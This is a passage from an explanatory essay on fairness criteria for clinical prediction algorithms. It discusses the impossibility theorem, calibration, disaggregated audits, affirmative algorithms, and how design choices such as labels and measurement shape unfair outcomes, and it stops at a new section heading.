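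The theorem shows that no imperfect tool can satisfy all of these criteria when base rates differ. People often describe it as a proof that fairness is impossible, but that follows only if fairness requires every one of the criteria, which is a moral assumption. The theorem gives us as much reason to drop one of the criteria as to give up on fairness. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a choice among the criteria.

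Given this result, almost every tool will fail some criterion, so a critic who finds a failure hasn't yet shown that anyone did something wrong. A company also can't show that its product is fair just by passing one test. Both have to explain why the criterion they chose matters for the decision in question.

Which statistic should be equal across groups often depends on what happens to flagged patients. Equal sensitivity seems most important if a flag brings only a nurse's visit, and equal false-positive rates matter more if it leads to an invasive biopsy. Chouldechova draws a similar distinction in criminal justice, where some scores lead to harsher penalties and others to extra support. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest keeping calibration and equalizing average scores across groups only for the people whose misclassification does more harm, though they leave open when this is possible.

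The theorem also takes the base rates as given. If group A has twice as much lung disease because its members live beside a motorway, the injustice lies in the 200 cases of disease, and equal false-positive rates would not prevent any of them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly criticises statistical criteria for overlooking social structure. The base rates might instead differ because doctors have missed cases in group B. Some of that group's 80 "false alarms" would then be undiagnosed patients, and the figures in the table would be wrong.

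In both cases the criteria depend on what *Y* measures. The care-management algorithm looked roughly calibrated when tested against cost. Hardt and colleagues concede a deeper limit by proving that two situations can produce identical statistics even when we would intuitively judge one fair and the other unfair. For example, a feature might differ between groups because it causes the disease, or because clinics record it differently. An auditor needs information beyond the eight counts to distinguish these explanations.

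### Before, during and after training

Once developers have chosen a fairness criterion, they can enforce it at three stages. Bian and You (2025) sort the large technical literature by stage in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

Before training, developers can change the data. They might give extra weight to records from a neglected group, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership but still predict illness. These methods do not change the model's design.

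During training, developers can penalise unfairness directly. Training normally reduces a measure of the model's error, and they can have it reduce a sum instead:

error + *λ* × (gap between the groups)

Developers can train a model to minimise its prediction error plus *λ* times a gap between groups, such as the difference in true-positive rates. If *λ* is zero, this is ordinary training. The larger *λ* is, the more accuracy the developers will give up to narrow the gap. They have to monitor both the error and the gap, because a model that flags nobody has no gap and satisfies equalised odds perfectly, but is useless.

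After training, developers can leave the model as it is and change how its scores become decisions. Hardt and colleagues do this for equal opportunity by choosing a separate threshold for each group, so that the model flags the same share of ill people in both. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because each threshold fixes both the true-positive and the false-positive rate, and the pairs of rates available for one group may not match those available for the other. They solve this by randomly choosing between two thresholds for some people, which lets them lower the model's performance for the group it predicts better until both groups have the same rates.

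Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss of accuracy. If a bank has to lower its accuracy for every group to match the group it predicts worst, it loses money until it collects better data on that group. The burden of poor prediction therefore moves from that group to the bank. The argument is weaker in a hospital, where patients bear much of the harm from lower accuracy. Doctors would also struggle to explain to a patient that a random draw determined whether she got a scan. Group-specific thresholds require the clinic to know each patient's group and to treat identical scores differently, which is controversial when the groups are defined by race.

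According to Bian and You, most fairness measures handle only one characteristic at a time, usually with two values. This problem affects all three stages. Imagine four equally large groups of ill patients. A model detects 90% of cases among Black men and White women, but only 70% among Black women and White men. Its detection rate is 80% for men, women, Black patients and White patients, so it passes separate audits by sex and by race. Auditors can check combinations of characteristics, but the groups quickly become small.

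All of these methods are purely technical fixes. Bian and You, who are computer scientists, see social questions as part of their job too. They want better measures and more attention to what the measures mean in society.

### Algorithms that work better for disadvantaged patients

If fairness means equal performance across groups, a model that works better for Black patients than for White patients is unfair. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) think it is sometimes acceptable for hospitals to use such a model, which they call an "affirmative algorithm".

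One example comes from knee arthritis. Doctors judge its severity from X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in a White British population. In the United States, Black patients and poorer patients report more pain than others, and differences in the X-ray grade explain little of this. A team led by Emma Pierson trained a model to predict the pain patients reported, using X-rays from a varied group of Americans, 20% of them Black. Its scores accounted for much more of the gap in pain than the standard grade did. A low grade can keep a patient from surgery and leave her with opioids.

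Pierson's team acknowledged that their model might be biased, possibly against groups such as White men. Nobody has shown that it is, but Grote and Keeling assume so for the sake of argument. They point out that an algorithm in a clinic usually advises a doctor, and that the final decision affects the patient. If the doctor's errors and the algorithm's errors run in opposite directions, they might offset each other and the final diagnoses might be fair.

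Grote and Keeling imagine a doctor who is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of White patients, and an algorithm for which these figures are reversed. If the two average their severity scores, they expect about 80% accuracy for both groups. This is a rough guess, because averaging two scores doesn't generally average their accuracy. If the algorithm assesses all the Black patients and the doctor all the White patients, accuracy is 90% for both groups. But Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement as degrading, and note that the doctor would have no reason to improve.

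They prefer a system in which the doctor and the algorithm both judge every X-ray, and the doctor defers to the algorithm when she is unsure and it is confident. In the ideal case, this also reaches 90% for both groups. To stop the doctor's bias from persisting, the algorithm could highlight the parts of the knee that influenced its score, and she could still assess some Black patients herself under supervision.

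The 90% figure depends on knowing when the doctor is likely to be right and when the software is, and doctors don't always use advice well. Grote and Keeling cite research on skin cancer in which inexperienced doctors relied too much on the software. They also describe an online experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people who saw a criminal risk score tended to raise their own risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones. The fairness of a score therefore doesn't determine whether the decisions made with it are fair.

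This argument departs only partly from the statistical view, because Grote and Keeling still compare accuracy between groups. But they measure the accuracy of the final diagnoses rather than of the software's scores, which seems right because a score affects patients only if someone acts on it. This also makes the audit harder, since a regulator can test software on stored images but has to watch doctors at work to test their decisions.

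Grote and Keeling deny that algorithms offer a quick fix for health inequality, and they set conditions for using an affirmative algorithm. It must suit its purpose. If Black patients' extra pain comes from stress or heavy physical work rather than the knee, more surgery could do more harm than good. Even if the cause is in the knee, a better grading scale might be simpler than an algorithm. The hospital must also keep using the algorithm as planned. A clinic short of money, for example, might gradually start letting the algorithm handle all its Black patients.

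The evaluation has to cover more than accuracy, including patients' relationships with their doctors and whether the hospital cuts other work against bias once it has the software. The people the tool will affect should have a say in its design. Grote and Keeling consider good evidence from real clinics most important, ideally from randomised trials combined with close observation of how staff and patients use the tool. The knee model had not met these demanding conditions when they wrote, because they had no causal explanation for the pain gap and no trial showing that patients fared better.

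### How often anyone checks

For most clinical algorithms, nobody has published the figures needed to apply any of these criteria, so the choice between them hardly arises. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 reported both the number of patients and the product's performance by age, sex or ethnicity, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report results by group, and manufacturer sponsorship made no clear difference.

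*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 influential papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None used a formal fairness metric, although comparisons of accuracy between groups were fairly common. In end-of-life care, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that eight of 121 studies reported performance by group or tried to reduce bias, while 105 did not mention equity. Many of the papers in these reviews came out before the TRIPOD+AI guidelines, so reporting may improve.

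Regulators' files are not much better. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023 and found demographic information for 4.5% of them and some assessment of bias for 8.7%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, among 168 devices from 2024, 43.5% of the public summaries gave patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. But a summary can describe the patients without reporting how well the device worked for each group. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

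These reviews count only published tests, and some companies and researchers may have run others that they didn't publish. Many existing studies are also too small to compare groups reliably. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 1,400 people of each sex to compare a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity in men and women with reasonable precision when a tenth of patients have the disease. One study with that share of patients had 1,232 people in total. Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small, and studies of rarer groups need to be even larger.

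*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that in 2023, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. Testing for bias has become more common since. But well-resourced hospitals tested far more often than rural hospitals and those in the most deprived areas, which treat many of the patients whom fairness criteria are meant to protect.

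## The view that a model answers for its predictions and not for society

People who put sound prediction first respond to the impossibility theorem by giving up most of the fairness criteria. They say a clinical model's task is to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or suffer some event. On this view, a model is fair if its estimates are accurate and calibrated, even when poverty or discrimination made some of the patients ill. By the same reasoning, a thermometer that shows a fever in a child who lives in a damp flat is not unfair, though the landlord may be to blame for the illness.

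### Shared goals and scarce places

This view is most convincing when patient and doctor want the same thing. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of a patient deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. If the estimate of her heart risk is too high, she may take pills she doesn't need, and if it is too low, she may go without protection. Her only interest is therefore in an accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent call such predictions "non-polar".

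A prediction is "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the person being assessed. People who need a donated organ or an intensive care bed want to rank high. People an agency is screening for child abuse, or doctors might hospitalize against their will, want to rank low. In these cases, the person being assessed wants a particular answer even though the decision-maker wants an accurate one.

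Paulus and Kent think that an unbiased model is enough for non-polar decisions, and that developers may even include race if it improves the estimates. Rationing is different because patients have competing claims. A more accurate ranking may help a hospital use its beds well, but a patient near the bottom can still ask why people like her keep missing out. Paulus and Kent suggest that the hospital either restrict the model to features with a well-established causal link to the outcome, leaving out race and its proxies, or compare how beds are divided between groups and correct the division. They admit that there is no agreed limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

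They also use "bias" more narrowly than most people do, for faults in the model, data or label that make predictions worse for some groups. These faults matter in both kinds of decision. For example, affluent people get more screening, so doctors find more of their thyroid and breast cancers. A model that learns from diagnoses will then direct more screening to them. An intensive care model trained on data from hospitals that give poor care or withdraw treatment early would predict a high risk of death for the kinds of patients those hospitals see, and doctors elsewhere might give up on such patients sooner. Both models could predict their labels very accurately, so the accuracy-first view only works if the label is right.

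Whether a decision is polar also depends on supply. Paulus and Kent note that doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose drug doses, which is non-polar, and to place patients on transplant lists, which is polar. Similarly, eye-screening referrals can be non-polar in a district where specialists have plenty of free appointments, because patients want a referral only if they need one. The same software can be used to ration care in a district where the queue is months long, because one patient's referral delays another's treatment.

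### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He asks which statistical criteria an algorithm must satisfy to be fair. One example of a perfectly fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to rule that criterion out.

He imagines handing people coins at random. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then assigned at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the labels to predict whose coin will land heads. A coin labeled 0.75 gets a score of 0.75, and any score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of heads. No algorithm could do better, and this one ignores which room each person is in.

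Hedden puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
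| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

Hedden checks eleven criteria, including equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates and demographic parity. The algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it satisfies because 75% of the people who score 0.75 get heads, whichever room they are in.

The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so the impossibility theorem cannot explain the gaps. They arise because most of room A's coins are fairly predictable, while all of room B's have close to even odds. In the same way, a clinical model will make more mistakes in a group with more borderline patients, even if it makes the best possible prediction for each of them.

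Hedden admits that real groups differ from his rooms. Being in room B does not affect which coin someone gets, and nobody has oppressed the people there for generations. He also grants that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough by itself. Perhaps a fair algorithm must also ignore group membership, but this can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. We can then calibrate the scores only by considering which room each person is in, and Hedden would be inclined to do so.

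His claim is about predictions, not about what people do with them. If using an accurate algorithm leads to injustice, he thinks the best remedy may be to change something else, such as the thresholds or the tax system. He compares this to charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour. The charge takes a bigger share of a poor driver's income, but the city doesn't need a complicated system of exemptions if the government cuts income tax for low earners at the same time.

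For a hospital, the equivalent would be to keep the accurate risk score and pay for patients' bus fares. This is sensible if both happen. But the hospital can install the score by itself, while the bus fares may depend on a different budget and a vote. If the fares are never funded, the hospital will be using the score on patients who get no help with travel.

### Other people's data

The label on each of Hedden's coins describes that coin. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that predictions about people rarely work like this. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow a thousand other 50-year-olds, count the cancer deaths, and assign her the resulting rate, because she cannot live the same decade repeatedly.

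Viganò and colleagues draw on the principle that we should treat people as individuals, which some moral philosophers defend. Judging someone by what similar people did goes against this principle, so it needs a justification. Better predictions may provide part of that justification, but perhaps only if the harm from errors is also proportionate across groups. Equalised odds, or another criterion that Hedden rejects, might then be necessary.

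The "might" is important because they show only that Hedden's coin example leaves the question open. In a second version of the example, Hedden has an algorithm predict something like loan default from people's ordinary features, some of which they may have acquired unfairly. He sorts those people into rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This version allows for predictions based on other people's data, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to it, although its groups are still artificial.

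The principle is also weak in medicine, where almost everything doctors know about a patient's future comes from other patients. Viganò and colleagues themselves cite the view that an emergency doctor should use group statistics if that improves the patient's chance of survival. Their objection is stronger when a hospital rations care, since a patient may lose a place because of what happened to other people.

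### What calibration leaves out

The philosopher Lily Hu criticizes calibration, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to its defenders' frequent claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a patient belongs to, because a patient belongs to many groups at once.

She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size, one for each combination of race (Black or White), age (20 or 35) and sex. The predicted outcome occurs in 80% of each race and 80% of each age group, so the algorithm passes audits by race and by age. But it occurs in 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily, one of these people, is a White woman aged 20. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we count her as White, 67.5% if we count her as a woman, and 70% if we count her as a White woman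 of 20. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and calibrating the score by race does not solve it.

Auditors can check more combinations of groups, but they can't check them all. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because for any other predictor, someone could define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Hu concludes that calibration's defenders need a better reason to rank it above the other criteria, not that calibration is worthless. She also argues that examples like the coins hide the problem, because each person in them belongs to one room and has no other characteristics.

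A calibrated score can also be nearly useless. Suppose half the patients in a group have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 50% risk, but the model gives them all 30%. The score is calibrated, since 30% of them will have one. If the clinic treats everyone above 40%, it treats nobody in this group. Suppose a second group has the same mix of risks, but the model correctly gives half the patients 10% and half 50%. These scores are calibrated too, but now the clinic treats half the group. Sharad Goel, whose work on borderline cases Hedden draws on, makes a similar concession in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, writing that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Anyone who holds the accuracy-first view should therefore also require the model to distinguish between patients within each group as well as the available data allow.

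### Why an audit by group can mislead

Disaggregated evaluation means testing a model separately on each group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best model that unlimited, representative data could produce. Even this model will usually perform better for some groups than for others.

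The meaning of a gap depends on why the groups differ, and the researchers use causal diagrams to distinguish the possible reasons. In some diagrams the features cause the disease, as high blood pressure causes strokes, while in others the disease causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. The table gives four simple cases, with invented medical examples.

| How the groups differ | Example | The best model that ignores group membership |
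|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: features differ, but the same features bring the same risk | One group has higher blood pressure, which raises stroke risk equally in both | Calibrated across groups, but error rates can differ |
| Outcome shift: the same features bring different risks | One group breathes dirtier air, which the records omit | Calibration can fail and error rates can differ |
| Label shift: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | One group has more pneumonia, with the same shadows on X-rays | Calibration can fail, but error rates match |
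| Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different | Heart attacks cause different symptoms in men and women | Calibration can fail and error rates can differ |

Hedden's rooms are an example of covariate shift, so we should expect unequal error rates there. Under label shift, the same gap would be suspicious, because any model that ignores group membership should have equal error rates. If developers add group membership to the features, the best model is calibrated in all four cases, but its error rates may be unequal in any of them.

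Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing a group's error rate with the overall rate after adjusting for differences in the mix of patients. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of clear-cut patients and 40% of borderline ones in each of two equally large groups. Group A is 80% clear-cut and group B is 80% borderline, so the model is wrong about 16% of group A, 34% of group B and 25% of everyone. If an auditor reweights the overall figure so that borderline patients count for 80% of it, as they do in group B, the overall error rate also becomes 34%. The different mix of patients therefore explains the whole gap. If part of the gap had remained, the auditor would have had to look for another cause.

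A model that predicts borderline cases very badly would still pass this check, as long as it did equally badly in both groups. The researchers confirmed their theory on simulated data and then tried the method on US census records rather than patients, predicting people's income and whether they had public health insurance. Using race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but made little difference for income.

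*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) applies a similar approach to medical scans. When the researchers found a gap between groups, they looked for clinical factors that were more common in one group and checked whether the gap persisted among patients with and without each factor. They still counted a gap as unfair if the factor that made it disappear had nothing to do with lung cancer risk, or differed between the groups only because of how the study had selected its patients.

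Equal error rates can also mislead. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B, where the other 100 look healthy in the records. The model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 10% of everyone else in both groups, so an audit using those records would show identical error rates. But in group B the model has flagged only 80 diagnosed patients and 10 undiagnosed ones, or 45% of those who are ill, compared with 80% in group A. As in the re-audit of the care-management algorithm, recalculating the figures from the same records won't reveal this difference unless someone knows, or assumes, how the diagnoses went missing.

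According to *KAISEN* (2026), an audit may find no gap because none exists, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small to show one, and the report looks the same in each case.

### Equality that makes predictions worse

If error rates are such an uncertain guide, forcing them to be equal could do harm. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested this on health records, using 25 combinations of a database, a predicted outcome and a patient characteristic such as race, sex or age. For each combination, they trained a series of models with increasingly strong penalties for differences between the groups' scores.

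The penalties almost always made predictions worse within the groups, on several measures of performance. Their effects on other kinds of fairness, such as equal calibration across groups, varied. When one group is sicker than another, predictions get worse because the model has to disregard some of the information that shows who is ill in order to give both groups the same spread of scores.

A related problem is levelling down. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), developers often close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better, which does not directly help the other group. If software catches every case of eye disease in one group and 97% in another, a developer could equalise the figures by making it miss 3% of cases in the first group. Some people might lose their sight as a result, and nobody would benefit.

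This is a serious objection to equalising detection rates when every patient who needs treatment can have it, but it is much weaker when the number of places is fixed. In the care-management programme, a place that a healthier White patient loses can go to a sicker Black patient, who then benefits. Developers can also close a gap by improving the model for the group it serves worse, although that usually takes longer than changing a threshold.

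The experiments also measured performance against recorded outcomes. If those records miss more illness in one group, a model that departs from them could score worse but be closer to the truth. The researchers think that neither fairness criteria nor performance figures show why health differs between groups, and they don't treat their results as vindicating accuracy. They urge developers to study the institutions in which doctors will use a model.

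### When critics may call an algorithm biased

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, defend accurate models in another way. They ask when critics are entitled to call an algorithm biased in public, such as in a regulation, a guideline or a protest. They argue that calling an algorithm biased in these settings is a demand that somebody fix it or stop using it. They say that making demands on people who could reasonably disagree is authoritarian, because it treats them as people we may push around.

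They set a high standard for reasonable disagreement. It must persist even when both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care enough about doing right. They think most definitions of algorithmic bias fail this test because those definitions rely on two disputed assumptions: that inequality is bad in itself, and that anything which adds to an unjust situation is wrong.

Muralidharan and colleagues' main example is eye screening. Human graders catch 90% of the referable cases among people who attend. A new algorithm catches 97% in an ethnic group called M and 100% in everyone else. It therefore helps both groups but creates a gap between them. An egalitarian would see something wrong with the gap. A sufficientarian, who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough, could reply that 97% is enough. A libertarian could point out that nobody has used force or deception.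 They conclude that if either the sufficientarian or the libertarian position is reasonable, critics should not publicly call the algorithm biased.

They then add background injustice to the case. Members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes, and probably more of those with eye disease, but only 7.3% of referrals. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure, badly paid work, so they can't afford time off for screening, and worse schooling has left them less aware of why it matters. The algorithm does nothing about attendance. Because it helps other patients slightly more, M's share of referrals falls to 7.1%. (In a footnote to the manuscript of *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, they note that they adapted the details from published studies, one of them about Singapore.)

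Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the new distribution may well be unjust, but they doubt that a diagnostic tool or the doctor who uses it is responsible for fixing job discrimination. Someone could reasonably hold that using the algorithm isn't wrong, so calling it biased is still not justified to everyone.

Muralidharan and colleagues make an exception when the algorithm falls below the standard of care. If it caught only 89% of cases in group M, doctors who used it would be giving those patients worse care than before. Every theory of justice they consider condemns this. A libertarian can call it deception, since patients expect at least the usual standard, and a utilitarian would use the algorithm only for the patients it helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being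 treated worse than one should be. Muralidharan and colleagues in effect allow an accusation of bias only when the patient has the second kind of complaint.

Arithmetic supports their view of where the problem lies. Suppose the graders used to make 1,000 referrals, 73 of them for members of M. With the algorithm, referrals rise from 73 to about 79 for M and from 927 to 1,030 for everyone else. M's share falls, although six more of its members are referred. Raising the algorithm's detection rate for M to 100% would add only two more. But if members made up 20% of people with referable disease and attended as often as everyone else, the algorithm would refer about 250 of them. Rejecting the algorithm because of the three-point gap would deprive M of those six referrals and do nothing about low attendance, which is the much larger problem.

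Their argument is less successful as a rule about what critics may say. They acknowledge that an algorithm can be objectionably biased even when critics should not say so publicly, which means a hospital can't cite their argument as proof that its software is fair. The rule also seems to fail its own standard, since people could reasonably disagree with the idea that public demands need everyone's reasonable agreement.

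It is also one-sided. When people reasonably disagree, the least demanding view is adopted, which usually means the hospital may carry on. But a health service that installs software also exercises power over patients who had no say. Muralidharan and colleagues require the critics to justify themselves to the hospital without requiring the hospital to justify the software to members of M.

The exception for the standard of care may also be larger than it looks. They define the standard as what a doctor's peers expect of her. Once most patients have software that catches every case, those peers may expect more than 90% of cases to be caught, and catching 97% could become substandard care.

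Finally, their verdict depends on who is using the algorithm. They suggest that attendance could be the responsibility of a government ministry, not of a doctor or even a hospital system. That is plausible for a private clinic that buys software to read its own patients' photographs. But in the UK, the screening programmes that grade the photographs also invite the patients, so poor attendance is their responsibility too.

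## The view that unfairness enters through design choices

Comparing a model to a thermometer assumes the thermometer works equally well on every patient. Someone had to design it, choose people to test it on and decide that temperature was worth measuring. Supporters of the design-choice view point out that clinical algorithms depend on similar decisions about which problem to solve, what to measure, which outcome to predict and where to set the threshold. People have usually made all of these decisions before anyone checks the model's error rates. A bad decision can lead to unfair care even if every record is accurate, as the care-management hospital's cost records were.

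Collecting more data from the group a model serves badly, the usual remedy for bias, may not be enough if those data are mislabelled. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted several datasets, including a set of chest X-rays. A model trained on the original X-rays detected disease in men and women at rates one percentage point apart. That gap grew to six points when the researchers removed every woman from the training data, to nine when they kept the women but relabelled a fifth of the sick ones as healthy, and to 48 when they relabelled all of the sick ones.

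The relabelled women resemble patients whose disease doctors have missed. To guard against such errors, developers have to notice that they chose to define "ill" as "recorded as ill" and that other definitions are possible.

### Five traps

Programmers learn early to define a system by its inputs and outputs. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse code without worrying about where it came from. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction works badly for fairness, because fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, and a model is only one part of an institution. The model and the people, rules, money and organisations around it form a sociotechnical system. The paper describes five traps for developers who ignore this wider system.

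Developers fall into the framing trap when they account for only part of the system that has to be fair. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a judge who follows a risk score only some of the time, so any guarantee about the score no longer applies to her decisions. In a hospital, a model might flag 80% of ill patients in each of two groups, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise equal detection rates. But if doctors follow up 90% of those flags in one group and 60% in the other, 72% of the first group's ill patients get care and only 48% of the second's.

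The portability trap is to assume that a tool that suits one setting will suit another. In Lin and Chen's medical example, a well-funded hospital may use diagnostic software to assist its doctors, while a clinic with few staff may have to rely on the software even if it performs poorly. The same error rate is more dangerous in the clinic because fewer people are there to catch the mistakes.

Selbst and colleagues describe a "formalism trap", which is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Fairness also depends partly on how and why a decision is made. For instance, firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, although she loses her job either way. Suppose two transplant centres each turn down 20% of candidates from every ethnic group, but one explains its decisions and hears appeals, while the other only sends a form letter.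 Both centres would score the same on a criterion that compares only rejection rates.

New technology can also change how people behave and what they value, which is the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with a real hospital case from the sociologist Steve Barley. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians who were already competing for influence began to fight over who could run the machine and who could interpret its pictures.

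Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may involve no new technology. A clinic with many missed appointments might commission a model to predict who won't turn up, and double-book those patients' slots. If those patients miss appointments because the last bus leaves at four, earlier appointments would help them more than double-booking, which would make them wait longer when they do come.

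Selbst and colleagues offer these points as warnings and don't estimate how often developers ignore them. Most of their examples come from courts and hiring. They concede that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and they give the fairly modest practical advice to test a model together with at least one social element, such as how professionals respond to it. Hedden also thinks that injustice can lie outside a model, but he concludes that we can often leave an accurate model alone and change something else. Selbst and colleagues want developers to study the conditions outside a model before they build anything.

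Engineers have been slow to consider this view. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering. All 45 defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. The 25 studies it examined from the humanities and social sciences focused much more on history and power.

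### A concept and its measurement

The numbers that go into the model raise a different problem. Social scientists call health, need and severity constructs, meaning that nobody can observe them directly. Researchers have to infer them from things like test results or bills, and every inference involves assumptions. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. The care-management algorithm, for example, used cost to measure need.

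They start with something simpler, a person's height. If *h* is her true height, the *n*th measurement is

*xₙ* = *h* + *eₙ*

where *eₙ* is the error. With a good ruler the errors average zero, so the mean of many measurements gets closer and closer to *h*. But men exaggerate their height on dating websites more often than women do, and by more. If the errors in a group average *b* instead of zero, the mean approaches *h* + *b*. Collecting more measurements makes the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to the truth.

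Jacobs and Wallach therefore want developers to test measurements as social scientists do. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year, so that measure was probably unreliable. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and they distinguish seven aspects of validity. The table applies these to the grades that radiologists give knee X-rays for arthritis.

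| Aspect of validity | What it requires | A question about knee grades |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Do badly worn knees get high grades? |
| Content | The measure covers all of the construct and nothing else | Do the grades cover every kind of damage that matters? |
| Convergent | It agrees with other sound measures of the construct | Do the grades match what MRI scans show? |
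| Discriminant | It doesn't pick up unrelated constructs | Do the grades depend on which hospital took the X-ray? |
| Predictive | It predicts related things that aren't part of it | Do patients with higher grades have more pain? |
| Hypothesis | It supports well-founded theories about the construct | Do the grades rise with age, as arthritis does? |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | Who gets surgery if surgeons follow the grades? |

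A test of predictive validity is easy to confuse with the accuracy test that developers normally run. An accuracy test compares the model's predictions with recorded labels that the developers held back. A model can do very well on this test even if the labels are all wrong in the same way. A test of predictive validity needs information from outside the label, as when Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost scores with blood tests.

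Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach don't say how much is enough. A manufacturer and its critics could run all seven tests and still disagree about whether the measure is good enough. In their medical example, Jacobs and Wallach also accept the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. They do so because the programmes' designers state it clearly, but it could still be false.

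Fairness is a construct too, and people have disagreed about it for millennia. Jacobs and Wallach think the dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score, was really about values. The two sides' criteria measure different ideas of fairness, and presenting the choice between them as a technical one makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

### How a goal becomes a label

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, found that choosing a label can be messier than a single decision made at the start. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American company, which they call DataVector, and followed a project at a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan.

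The project's manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the staff turned to credit scores. They had scores for only about a tenth of the people, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Somebody pointed out that applicants with scores above 500 usually got their loans, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than chance for the many people whose range included the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

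Each step was a sensible response to a practical difficulty, and nobody ever decided that "quality" should mean a score of 501. Passi and Barocas conclude that such decisions can determine whether the result is fair, but rarely involve explicit discussion of ethics. Their evidence comes from one company selling car loans, a business very different from medicine. But the care-management label has a similar history, in which need replaced benefit and was then itself replaced by cost.

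Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of label affects fairness: an outcome may be more common, less accurately recorded, or harder to predict in one group than in another. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who are recovering badly from surgery. It could predict readmissions, but these leave out patients who struggle to get back to the hospital. It could predict reports of pain, but some patients don't report their pain. Deaths are recorded more reliably, but they are rare and come too late to help those patients. All three labels are defensible, and each would lead the hospital to prioritize different patients.

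*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) adds two decisions to the choice of label: which inputs are acceptable and which population the model should cover. It recommends checking all three with validity tests like Jacobs and Wallach's, but leaves the detailed procedures to future work.

### Choosing a problem

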